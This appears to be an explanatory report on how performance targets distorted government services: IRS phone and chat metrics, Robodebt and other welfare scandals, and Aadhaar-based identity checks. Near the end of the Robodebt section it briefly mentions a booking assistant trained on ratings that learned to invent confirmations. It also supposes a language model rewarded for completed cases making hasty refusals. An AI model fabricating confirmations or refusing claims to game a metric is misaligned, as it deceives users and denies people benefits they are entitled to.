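The seven extra people on the phones answer 56 calls, one an hour each, and leave 68 cases unopened. Some of the people waiting on those cases will call to ask what has happened, which adds to the next day's calls. In the 2025 filing season, the IRS had about 2.6 million unprocessed amended returns and nearly 750,000 unanswered letters and similar cases.

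The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why targets can have this effect. In their multitask model, an employer wants an employee to do several things but can measure some of them much better than others. A stronger reward for the measured task makes the employee work harder at it, but also draws time away from the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores might spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

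A simplified version fits the tax office. Let P be the public value of the hours staff spend on phones, and Q the public value of the hours they spend on paper. The best split is where one more hour would add as much to P as to Q. Suppose managers earn credit of a for each unit of P and b for each unit of Q. They move people to the phones until a times the gain from one more hour there equals b times the gain from one more hour on paper. If a and b are equal, this is the best split. If b is close to zero, they keep moving people until an extra hour on the phones adds almost nothing, even though that hour would have closed a case if spent on paper.

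Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to reward the measured task weakly or not at all. Another solution is to give the tasks to different people. The Advocate has made both kinds of proposal. She wants the IRS to drop level of service as its benchmark, and to keep its identity theft assistance staff off the phones until they can resolve a case in 90 days on average, down from 21 months in 2025.

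The model predicts what happened at the IRS, but only if the tasks compete for the same hours. It also describes work that is hard to measure, whereas the IRS can easily count its paper cases, so the Treasury could have included them in its target.

SSA's transfers from field offices carry a similar risk. The agency's own figures show no such harm so far. Its backlog of new disability claims has fallen by a third since June 2024, although part of that fall may have come before the transfers. Other effects may take longer to appear. At the June 2026 hearing, a union leader said that staff were told to finish calls in five to six minutes, and that inconsistent coordination between offices was producing repeat callers.

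### A lower target in 2026

For the 2026 filing season, the IRS lowered its phone service target so that more employees could work on paper cases. Level of service on the Accounts Management lines was 73 percent, with an average wait of 8 minutes. In *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026), the Taxpayer Advocate Service judges that the change helped many people whose letters and account problems might otherwise have waited much longer, with only modestly worse service for callers, but it does not give the number of extra cases closed. The IRS had also lost 22 percent of its customer service representatives before the change, so the longer waits had more than one cause.

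The IRS received 48.1 million calls across all lines in the season. Employees answered 9.9 million, or 21 percent, and the average wait was 14 minutes. A year earlier, they answered 25 percent, with an average wait of 8 minutes. The results for four of the busiest lines show that service was uneven.

| Line | Calls received | Answered by staff | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances due and payment plans | 3.4 million | 31% | 45 minutes |
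| Individual income tax | 2.7 million | 67% | 8 minutes |
| Taxpayer Protection Program | 2.4 million | 19% | 20 minutes |
| Priority line for tax professionals | 1.0 million | 72% | 8 minutes |

The 73 percent figure does not cover the payment and Taxpayer Protection lines, which are outside Accounts Management. People call the payment line when they can't pay what they owe and want to avoid falling further behind. They call the Taxpayer Protection line when the IRS has frozen their return on suspicion of identity theft and they must prove who they are to get their refund. Changing the Accounts Management target does not help either group unless the IRS also adds staff to their lines.

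### What happens after someone answers

The formula counts a call as a success once an employee answers it. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recorded calls from February to May 2025 on Accounts Management and compliance lines. They found that 148 callers received acceptable service and that staff were generally courteous and accurate.

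The other 52 calls (26 percent) fell short, some in more than one way. In 22 cases the call dropped, the employee ended it too early or a promised transfer never happened. Excessive time on hold affected 20 calls, and inaccurate information affected 14. Rudeness, probably the easiest fault for a caller to notice, was the rarest, with 7 calls.

Callers received inaccurate information in 14 of 200 calls, or 7 percent. Auditors found a rate of one in three in the late 1980s, so the IRS's tax staff have probably become much more accurate, though the two studies used different methods and calls. The level of service metric could not have shown this improvement. TIGTA estimated that about a million callers received poor service in the three months. The share of callers who received poor service was 34 percent on the Accounts Management lines and 18 percent on the compliance lines, but the margins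 of error overlap, so the Accounts Management lines, which have the publicised target, may not have been worse.

### Voicebots and their ratings

The IRS sent about 35 million calls to voicebots in 2025. The level of service formula excludes these calls, so a voicebot can raise the level of service without helping anyone. Suppose that of 100 callers, 60 reach an employee and 40 hang up in the queue. The level of service is 60 percent. If the agency instead sends 20 of those 40 to a voicebot, and they hang up without getting any useful information, employees still answer 60 calls, but out of a total of 80 instead of 100. The level of service rises to 75 percent.

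Some IRS voicebots help people, for example by letting them set up payment plans at any hour, which could save them a 45-minute wait. But 62 percent of the 23.4 million callers who reached the voicebot on the main individual tax line went on to an employee. These callers had to explain their problem again because the IRS's systems could not pass on what they had told the voicebot.

The IRS division that collects debts judges its voicebots by "containment", the share of calls that stay within the voicebot. In 2025 this was 2.98 percent, which suggests that the voicebots deflected few calls. Even a high figure would not prove that they worked, because a caller who gives up also counts as contained.

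From January to August 2025, 49 percent of people who rated the IRS's refund voicebot said it had not helped, as did 60 percent of those who rated its voicebot for amended returns. For the chatbots on the IRS website, 80 percent of responses were negative. Some of these people may have received accurate but unwelcome news, such as a delayed refund. Even so, 80 percent is high enough to justify reading a sample of the conversations to find out why.

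The IRS has since introduced a longer survey that asks whether the bot was easy to use and whether it helped with the person's issue. The Taxpayer Advocate Service replies in *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service* that satisfaction data alone will not identify why a conversation failed.

### What replaces level of service

On 26 January 2026, the IRS replaced the "level of service" measure in Accounts Management with an "assistor service rate", which counts live chats with employees as well as calls. It also planned to introduce a "customer response rate" by 1 October, which would divide the total number of calls, chats and paper cases that staff deal with in a year by the number received.

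In the invented office, managers would get a higher combined rate by keeping seven people on paper cases, where they close 68, than by moving them to the phones, where they would answer only 56 calls. The combined rate removes much of the distortion in the old target, but it counts a two-minute call the same as an identity theft case that has been open for two years. When the phones are busy enough for each employee to answer four calls an hour, managers could still raise the rate by leaving difficult cases alone. The Advocate supports the new measure only if it also records whether the person's issue was resolved.

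Bisignano, who now runs the IRS as well as SSA, has announced other metrics for the IRS, including average speed of answer, the share of callers who hang up and time spent on the line. Tax Policy Center's *Will New IRS Performance Metrics Measure Up?* says these may be an improvement. The share of callers who hang up would at least show some of the failures that SSA's average leaves out.

Average speed of answer also understates how long some IRS callers wait, because the agency treats each transfer as a new call. Someone who waits ten minutes, reaches the wrong department and waits another ten counts as two ten-minute waits. TIGTA found that IRS employees transferred about a third of calls in the 2024 fiscal year without resolving them. Some of those transfers were necessary, for example to find an interpreter.

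### "Resolved or deflected"

The addition of live chats to the main measure makes it important to know what the IRS counts as a successful chat. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) examined the chats run by its collection service, which deals with unpaid tax and missing returns. A person starts with a chatbot that gives preprogrammed replies (it does not use generative AI) and can then ask for an employee. When the chat ends, the employee chooses one of three codes:

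- "Resolved or deflected" means that the employee dealt with the question or referred the person to another part of the IRS.
- "Disconnected" means that one side left or the connection failed.
- "Referred to ACS" means that the employee could not help and told the person to ring the collection service.

The first code covers both solved problems and referrals. Someone who arranges a payment plan and someone who leaves with the name of another department both count as resolved, so the IRS can't tell from its codes how many people had their problem solved.

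It also left out people who gave up before an employee joined the chat. The auditors added them back for February 2023 to December 2024.

| How the chat ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved or deflected | 290,181 | 46% |
| Abandoned before reaching an employee | 136,838 | 22% |
| Disconnected | 127,288 | 20% |
| Referred to the telephone line | 81,377 | 13% |

The last three rows make up 54 percent of the total. Excluding the abandoned chats would have raised the share resolved or deflected from 46 percent to 58, so whether most chats appear to succeed or fail depends on whether the total includes abandoned ones.

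The auditors warned that these figures were unreliable. The reports contained 635,684 outcomes for 613,056 chats. Some employees had chosen several codes for one chat, and others had chosen none. If the 22,628 surplus outcomes were the only error, the unresolved share would be between 53 and 56 percent. The missing codes widen that range, so the share can only be given as about half.

Other numbers were impossible. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allowed no more than three. IRS technicians thought employees were leaving finished chats open, which would inflate both the length of each chat and the number in progress. By December 2025, neither they nor the supplier had confirmed the cause.

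The auditors read transcripts from 40 employees and found that 24 had actually handled more than one chat at once. Twelve of them had dealt with one person while a chat with another, whose identity they had verified, was still open. Overlapping chats can look efficient in a report of chats per employee, but they increase the risk of sending one person's tax details to another. The sample was not random, so the proportions may not apply to all staff.

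The IRS made live chat permanent in June 2025 without evaluating it. In its documents, the IRS credited the expanded chat service with saving time for taxpayers and staff, and the chatbots with reducing demand for telephone help. TIGTA found no analysis to support either claim. Both may be true, but people who couldn't get help in a chat might also have phoned afterwards, adding to the calls.

The IRS could have started an evaluation with users' feedback, but it had stopped surveying people after live chats in September 2022. Its chatbot still asked two questions at the end of a conversation and thanked people for feedback that would help improve the service, although officials told the auditors they did not collect or review the answers. The worry that an agency might train an AI system on citizens' ratings therefore does not apply here.

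A few complaints could have exposed the chatbot's faults. It failed to recognise, or answered inadequately, 44 of the 53 search terms the auditors tried, including "debit card", and it replied to some with computer code. The IRS accepted all nine of the audit's recommendations and says it has corrected the broken links and inadequate responses. A year after making live chat permanent, it was planning to look for measures of whether the service works.

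## Robodebt and other welfare scandals: which targets did the harm

The telephone and chat figures at the IRS and the Social Security Administration mostly concealed lost time and unanswered questions. Some automated welfare systems have done more serious harm by demanding money people did not owe or stopping payments they were entitled to. The agencies involved in these scandals, which critics of metrics in government AI often cite, were pursuing rather different metrics from the ones that cause concern today.

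Robodebt, a debt recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019, is the best documented of these scandals. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents before it reported in July 2023.

### Savings promised before anyone had tested the method

Australians on income support must report their earnings every fortnight because the law bases each fortnight's payment on that fortnight's income. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, had long compared these figures with the annual earnings that employers reported to the tax office. Each year it selected about 20,000 files where an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if the difference remained unexplained, asked the employer for details.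 The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), stresses that a mismatch was only a reason to investigate.

In 2014, staff in DHS's compliance branch were under pressure to carry out more reviews and proposed automating the process. The government adopted the idea in its May 2015 budget, as the main part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The plan called for 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, about 14 times as many for each year as officers had done by hand. According to a 2017 audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), DHS received A$204.8 million for the package and committed to gross savings of A$1,663.4 million, about eight dollars for every dollar of funding.

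This forecast was based on the assumption that the unreviewed files also contained many debts. But a mismatch does not prove an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the most promising files, which had probably yielded most of the money.

Automation also moved the burden of proof onto recipients, because DHS now treated the tax office's figure as correct unless the person could disprove it. DHS sent letters telling people to go online and explain the difference, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. Its website had told them they needed to keep payslips for only six months. If someone did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the software calculated a debt by income averaging and could add a 10 percent penalty.

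### How income averaging creates a false debt

Income averaging divides a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and assumes the person earned that amount in each. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. The year's income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

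Suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, that the first A$100 of earnings doesn't affect it, and that every dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. The software would conclude that the person had received too much:

(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 a fortnight

450 × 13 = A$5,850 in total

The 10 percent penalty would bring this to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing. The next table compares four invented people who each earned A$26,000 in the year and spent 13 fortnights on benefit.

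| Earnings | Reported while on benefit | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 a fortnight, only when off benefit | Nothing (correct) | 0 | A$5,850 |
| A$1,000 a fortnight all year | A$1,000 a fortnight (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| A$1,000 a fortnight all year | Nothing (incorrect) | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| A$2,000 a fortnight, only when on benefit | Nothing (incorrect) | A$7,800 | A$5,850 |

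Averaging gives the right answer for the two people with steady earnings and the wrong answer for the other two. The fourth person is charged too little, since someone earning A$2,000 a fortnight should have received no benefit. The first, third and fourth people have the same annual income and declared nothing while on benefit, so their data look identical and the software cannot distinguish who was honest.

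Averaging was reasonable where other evidence showed that a person's income was steady, and before Robodebt DHS had seldom used it, usually with the person's agreement. But many people claim benefits because their work is irregular. In 2014, before the scheme began, DHS compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95 percent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't show how large the differences were or how many people owed nothing, but it should have ruled out averaging as the sole basis for a debt.

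False debts counted towards the savings, as real ones did. The proposal to Cabinet promised savings of A$1.1 billion from the 866,857 reviews, an average of about A$1,270 each. The false debt of A$5,850 in the example would have equalled the average savings promised from more than four reviews.

### Letters without a telephone number

The Royal Commission established that DHS designed the letters to keep people from phoning. Staff who had received advice on "behavioural insights" made a conscious decision to leave out the compliance division's number, so that people would have to respond online. DHS also told compliance officers to direct people to the website. DHS wanted people to respond online because the predicted savings depended on most reviews needing no staff.

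The online portal also kept people away from staff, and DHS had not tested its screens with users. Some people logged on and confirmed the tax office's figure because it was correct for the whole year. Nothing warned them that DHS would average the amount and use it to raise a debt.

Many people never responded to DHS. In pilots with 2,600 people in 2015, about 60 percent did not reply, far more than the budget forecast had assumed. Once the system was running, some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. By 27 January 2017, DHS had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

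Under Robodebt, DHS could record a debt when someone failed to answer a letter, so poor communication improved its results. This advantage did not last, because so many people needed help that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency workers to handle their enquiries.

### What DHS counted as success

Senior decision-makers judged the scheme by the number of reviews DHS completed and the money saved, according to passages of the Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. During 2016, briefings to the minister described unprecedented numbers of reviews and large savings but left out the system's faults and staff concerns. Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, testified that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the government's budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, 2022).

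There is less evidence about how DHS measured individual employees. A former compliance officer, who testified under the name Craig Simpson, said that a spreadsheet in his office ranked officers by the calls they made and the debts they raised. The news report *Robodebt royal commission* quotes him describing "a total obsession with getting numbers". He worked there only from May to December 2015, before the online system started. His account is one person's testimony, not a finding of the Commission, but it fits what the Commission found about his superiors.

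The savings figures were disputed. The Australian National Audit Office examined seven compliance measures, including the early part of Robodebt, and judged that four had missed their savings targets. The Department of Human Services (DHS) replied that the seven together had beaten their target by 26.7 percent. The two agencies used largely the same data but different methods. For most of the measures, DHS had no system that could show how much debt it had collected.

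The ANAO mainly examined whether DHS had planned the measures well, monitored them effectively and achieved the expected savings. None of this required the auditors to check whether people owed the debts. An agency could therefore have raised many false debts and still passed the audit, provided it documented its assumptions and met its targets.

### Five years of warnings

The first warnings came before the scheme existed. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts based on averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, had reservations that year about putting the proposal forward without testing. The document sent to a Cabinet committee in March 2015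 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that DHS would assess income as before.

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that the new process did not gather enough information to investigate a mismatch properly. DHS went ahead, and in September began sending 20,000 letters a week. Social security complaints to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, almost doubled between October and December, according to a former ombudsman official's testimony reported in InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister and explained why averaging gave wrong results.

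DHS defended itself by saying that about 80 percent of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20 percent an error rate, which DHS denied. Neither figure measured how many of the debts were correct. A system that can raise a debt when someone fails to reply will turn a high share of letters into debts, whether or not people owe anything.

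The minister improved the system in early 2017. He made it easier to use and required a member of staff to take a manual step before DHS calculated a debt by averaging. But he left averaging in place, and over the three financial years from July 2017, DHS used it in between 52 and 66 percent of debts.

The complaints led to an investigation by the Ombudsman, which might have ended the scheme. DSS first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then supplied it along with a false explanation of why the advice no longer applied. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised how the system operated but accepted that the scheme's debts were accurate, given the information available to DHS. Ministers cited the report to defend the scheme for the next two years.

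Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals also rejected debts calculated by averaging income. In March 2017 one member decided that averaging alone was not enough evidence of a debt, and DHS did not appeal. In cases like this, DHS corrected the individual's debt but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish such decisions. In August 2018 outside lawyers gave DSS a draft opinion that the method was unlawful, and DSS never had it finalised.

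Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged data alone.

### The bill and the findings

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report from 2022, estimates that 433,000 people received illegitimate debts.

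The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after DHS pursued them for debts, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. The agency that succeeded DHS could not say how many, and the Commission accepted that this information would be difficult to collect.

The scheme also failed to save money overall. Over its life, including later extensions, the government budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion. It achieved an estimated A$406 million and spent A$971 million on running the scheme and winding it up, a net loss of A$565 million. A complete account of savings would therefore have shown that Robodebt lost money. But ANAO says compliance savings arise when an agency reduces a payment or raises a debt, which can be years before anyone knows whether the debt would be upheld if challenged.

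The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that officials document the assumptions behind promised savings and offer vulnerable people more face-to-face help. In its preface, it criticised the lengths to which public servants had gone "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". It also referred six people to a new anti-corruption body.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of DHS intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 about the use of averaging, and Serena Wilson of DSS intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when Cabinet approved the scheme. The Commission did not refer the two officials for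 prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence.

The report also suggests that targets deserve only part of the blame. It attributes Withnell's conduct partly to an unrealistic timetable and pressure from a senior official to deliver the programme within early cost predictions, but also to his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law and its failure to involve the department's lawyers properly. A separate inquiry into officials' conduct, quoted in The New Daily (2024), concluded that some had probably drowned out criticism "to pursue an operational objective". According to SBS, it also found that intimidating leaders made staff feel unable to raise risks.

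The savings target explains why the Department of Human Services wanted a cheap way to raise debts and was reluctant to give it up, but not why officials misled other departments and the Ombudsman. Many agencies have savings targets and do not deceive the people who check their work.

### Four other cases

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether parents had qualified. After a widely publicised fraud by a Bulgarian gang in 2013, politicians demanded tougher enforcement. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a business case in which the money recovered was supposed to pay for the extra anti-fraud work, which gave officials a reason to recover as much as possible.

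The authority often reclaimed a whole year's benefit when parents could not document a small part of their costs. For example, a parent who received €9,000 towards a €10,000 childcare bill, but could prove paying only €800 of the remaining €1,000, might have to repay all €9,000. The authority also used a self-learning model to choose which applications staff should check, and not having Dutch nationality counted as a sign of risk in that model. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in 2020. The government resigned in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

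Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to replace old computers, cut costs and detect fraud. It checked people's claims against employers' records, and could spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's. It sent people a questionnaire, often through online accounts they no longer used, and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not reply. The penalty was usually four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of receiving $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 before interest.

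The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and found 93 percent of them wrong. It had falsely accused about 40,000 people in total. The state stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, refunded about $21 million and later settled a class action for $20 million. Penalties had raised the balance of one of the agency's funds from a few million dollars to more than $150 million. Nobody has shown that the state designed MiDAS to raise money, but for a time false accusations looked like successful fraud detection and brought in revenue.

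In December 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to modernise and help run its eligibility system for food assistance, health cover and cash benefits. Virginia Eubanks describes the sharp rise in refusals that followed in her book *Automating Inequality*. She points out that the contract's metrics covered how fast call centres responded but not whether decisions were accurate.

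In the lawsuit that followed, a state official testified that, to improve their timeliness figures, the contractors' staff would often recommend refusing an application and then tell the applicant to appeal. A refusal improves the figures because it counts as a decision. Suppose 100 people apply, the limit is 30 days, and 30 applications still lack a document on the last day. Staff would decide 70 percent of the applications on time if they waited for the documents, but 100 percent if they refused those 30 people.

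The official was giving evidence for the side suing IBM, but federal quality checks support his account. According to Eubanks, the error rate in Indiana's food assistance programme rose from 5.9 percent in 2006 to 19.4 percent in 2008, mostly because of wrongful refusals. This outcome measure recorded the harm, but the contractors' performance targets did not depend on it. The state cancelled the contract in 2009, and the courts eventually ordered IBM to pay it a net $78 million.

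In August 2025 the British government announced that HMRC, the tax authority, would use travel records to find people who were still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In a pilot, HMRC had stopped payments to about 2,600 people and saved £17 million, and the government expected the full programme to save £350 million over five years. HMRC then suspended payments to about 23,500 families.

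The travel records were often incomplete, and thousands of the families had never moved abroad. Some families from Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the data showed them leaving and never returning. In the pilot, HMRC had also checked whether parents were still on a British payroll, but it dropped this step to streamline the wider programme. After reports in the Guardian and elsewhere that autumn, HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check and gave families a month to respond before stopping their payments.

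### How far these cases support the worry about AI

All five agencies had a goal that was easier to count than the correctness of their decisions, whether it was savings, fraud findings or speed. Their errors could also improve the count. A false debt looked like a saving, a false accusation looked like a fraud detected, and a wrongful refusal looked like a prompt decision. In four of the five cases, people's silence also worked in the agency's favour, because officials or software treated a missing reply or document as grounds for a debt or refusal. (In Britain, HMRC suspended payments before families could reply.)

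Goodhart's law does the most damage under these conditions, which could recur with an AI agent. A contract that pays for completed cases would reward hasty refusals by a language model, just as it rewarded them from Indiana's contractors. The cases are strong evidence that agencies may defend a favorable figure long after they have reason to doubt it.

The five scandals are much weaker evidence about satisfaction scores and engagement metrics, because neither was the driving target in any of them, and none of the agencies trained a model on users' approval. A technical study by the consultancy Deloitte for the Royal Commission found no AI in Robodebt, only fixed rules. MiDAS and the British suspensions relied on data matching, and Indiana's refusals came largely from people following rigid procedures. Only the Dutch risk model learned from data, and officials still decided how much parents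 had to repay.

Fixed rules can repeat a mistake hundreds of thousands of times, but outsiders can identify the mistake. The Australian charities worked out from the method why averaging would fail. A fault would be harder to find in a model trained on ratings, such as the booking assistant that learned to invent confirmations though nobody had programmed it to.

The most important difference is that these agencies ignored their users and made them miserable, whereas the worry about satisfaction scores is that agencies will please users at the expense of accuracy. If DHS managers had needed good ratings from the people who received their letters, they would have had a reason to print a telephone number and to check a debt before demanding payment. Advocates of using more satisfaction data in government can therefore fairly cite Robodebt.

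### Would complaints or ratings have exposed the harm sooner?

Complaints exposed Robodebt, rising sharply within three months of its full launch in September 2016, but the government took another three years to stop it. In the Netherlands, the national ombudsman published a critical report in 2017 about the treatment of 232 families, more than three years before the government resigned. HMRC, by contrast, changed course within weeks of the first press reports. These cases suggest that how officials responded to complaints mattered more than how soon they received them.

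Ratings would probably have been less useful, because they leave out people who never reach the service. Suppose DHS sends letters to 100 people, 40 go online, and 24 of those 40 rate the portal well. The satisfaction score is 60 percent, but the 60 people who did not go online receive averaged debts, perhaps without seeing the letter.

Satisfaction ratings could also have misled DHS after the improvements of early 2017. An easier website would plausibly have raised satisfaction among its users, and a patient, friendly chatbot might have raised it further. DHS could then have reported that it had listened to its users and fixed the problem, even though it was still calculating unlawful debts.

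A complaint does not show whether a debt is wrong. In the table of four people, the first owes nothing and the third owes A$5,850, but both might give the service one star. To tell them apart, someone has to find out what each person earned in each fortnight. Before 2015, DHS's compliance officers did this by reading the file and, where necessary, asking the employer.

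## Digital identity: enrolment and login rates against people shut out

Robodebt pursued people the government already had on record, but a person can also lose a benefit earlier, by failing to prove who they are. Governments use digital identity checks to stop people claiming in false names and to save honest claimants from carrying documents around. They usually report how many people have enrolled and how many checks succeed, but either figure can be high while entitled people go without benefits.

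### How an identity check guards a benefit

Most systems have four stages, and people can drop out at each of them.

1. At enrolment, an identity agency records a person's name and photograph, often with fingerprints or iris scans, and issues a number or a login. Someone without a birth certificate, or too ill to travel, may never get this far.
2. The benefits agency then links that number to its own record of the person. A misspelt name or a wrong date of birth can block the link.
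3. Each time the person claims or collects something, they authenticate, which means showing that they match the enrolled record. They may use a fingerprint, a face scan or a code sent to a phone. Worn fingertips, an old photograph, a lost phone or a dead network can all cause a failure.
4. When authentication fails, a fallback such as a paper document or a member of staff should let the person through. Some systems have none, and some have one that staff don't know about.

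AI is used mainly at the third stage, for face matching. A model converts the live image and the stored photograph into lists of numbers, measures how similar they are, and accepts the person if the similarity is above a threshold. A higher threshold stops more impostors but also rejects more genuine people, particularly those whose appearance has changed since the photograph was taken.

Suppose 1,000 households are entitled to food rations and the scanner fails to recognise 50 of them. In the second month, those 50 don't bother to come.

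| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled households | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Households that try to authenticate | 1,000 | 950 |
| Households that succeed | 950 | 950 |
| Reported success rate | 95% | 100% |
| Share of entitled households that get food | 95% | 95% |

The success rate rises by five points, to 100 percent, although nobody is better fed. If officials then delete the 50 households from the list as inactive, the share of listed households served will also be 100 percent.

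Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how failures are spread across people. For example, people might collect a ration 24 times a year, with 98 percent of checks succeeding. If failures are random, about 38 percent of people will miss at least one ration in the year, and most of them will miss only one. If the same people fail every time, 2 percent will get nothing all year. The second pattern is more likely when worn fingerprints cause the failures, and it is much more serious for those affected.

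### Aadhaar and the Jharkhand experiment

India's Aadhaar, the largest system of this kind, links a 12-digit number to a resident's fingerprints, irises and photograph. Programmes that rely on it include the Public Distribution System, through which private dealers sell heavily subsidised grain to about 800 million people. Dealers have long diverted some of the grain and sold it elsewhere. Economists call this leakage and measure it as the difference between the grain the state sends to dealers and the grain households receive.

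The best evidence on whether biometric checks reduce leakage comes from the eastern state of Jharkhand. For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million beneficiaries, introduced the checks. Households in 87 randomly chosen sub-districts had to authenticate to buy their grain, while those in the other 45 bought it as before until May 2017. The economists surveyed households early that year.

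The checks by themselves did not reduce leakage. They raised the average household's cost of collecting its ration, in travel and lost time, by 17 percent, although the sum was small. The 23 percent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand fared worst, losing 10 percent of their benefits.

One explanation for the lack of savings is that impersonation was never the main problem. Drèze and two co-authors point out in their reply, *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, that leakage was about 20 percent in the sub-districts without the checks and that at most 3 percent of ration cards there were fake. Much of the loss came from dealers who gave real customers less than their full ration, which a fingerprint check cannot detect.

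In July 2017 the state began to use the new electronic records in a second way, called reconciliation. Until then, it had sent each dealer enough grain for every card on the list. Under reconciliation, it subtracted the stock that the records showed the dealer still had. A dealer who received 2,000 kilos and recorded sales of 1,800 would get only 1,800 the next month, so the dealer would have no reason to hide the other 200.

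The state also applied this rule retroactively. According to its records, the average dealer in the 87 sub-districts was holding more than 7,700 kilos of unsold grain, roughly a month's supply, but many had already disposed of theirs. Shipments to dealers in these areas fell by about 38 percent, and households bore 49 percent of the reduction. In the first month, 1.6 million more people than before got no ration at all. Both dealers and households complained, and the government withdrew the policy within four months, then brought it back in August 2018.

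Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a success against corruption. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but at a substantial cost to legitimate beneficiaries, 1.5 to 2 million of whom lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. They also argue that a fresh start, without the claim on past stocks, might have cut leakage and spared households. Drèze replies that the state only recovered some earlier losses for a few weeks, and that the argument for a fresh start is speculative. He and his co-authors call the episode "pain without gain", the conclusion they had drawn from their own survey of 890 households in June 2017.

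Both sides agree on the randomised part of the study, which found exclusion and no fall in leakage. The evidence that leakage fell later comes from a weaker method, a comparison of the months before and after reconciliation, and the effect had largely faded within three months. An official who looked only at the authentication rate would have learned nothing about exclusion or leakage.

### A favourable experiment in Andhra Pradesh

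The same three economists had earlier found much better results in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014) reports on an experiment with biometric smartcards that covered 158 sub-districts and 19 million people. The state used the cards to pay pensions and wages from the national scheme that guarantees rural households paid work. Wage payments became faster and more predictable, leakage fell in both programmes, and people did not lose access. The time workers saved was alone worth as much as the system cost, and beneficiaries overwhelmingly preferred the cards.

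Andhra Pradesh differed from Jharkhand in two ways that probably matter most. Its reform changed who delivered the money and brought the payment point closer to people's homes, so it offered them more than an identity check. The state also kept paying people who had no card or could not use it. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar's later review of a decade of such reforms lists building in safeguards as the first of its five policy suggestions.

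### When a deleted card counts as a saving

India's government claims large savings from digital identity and direct payments. DBT Bharat's *Estimated Benefits/ Gains from DBT and Other Governance Reforms*, an official table, puts the savings up to March 2025 at ₹5.14 trillion. Food rations account for 61 percent of this, which the table attributes to the deletion of 63.6 million "duplicate and fake/ non-existent" ration cards.

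Some of those cards were certainly fake, and removing them freed money for people who needed it. But Jharkhand's experience suggests that others may have been genuine. In 2017 the state cancelled ration cards not linked to Aadhaar, and later listed the cancellation of "fake" cards among its achievements. Its figures for the number cancelled ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. Drèze cites the Jharkhand study's own data as evidence that most of the cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer and of lower caste than others. Nobody had told them why they lost their cards. Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger, belonged to one of these families.

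A wrongful deletion adds as much to the savings figure as a correct one, just as a false debt did under Robodebt. If one in ten of the 63.6 million deleted cards had belonged to an entitled household, about ₹313 billion of the claimed savings would be the value of food the state owed to poor people. Nobody knows the true proportion, and the official table gives no sign that anyone checked a sample of the deletions.

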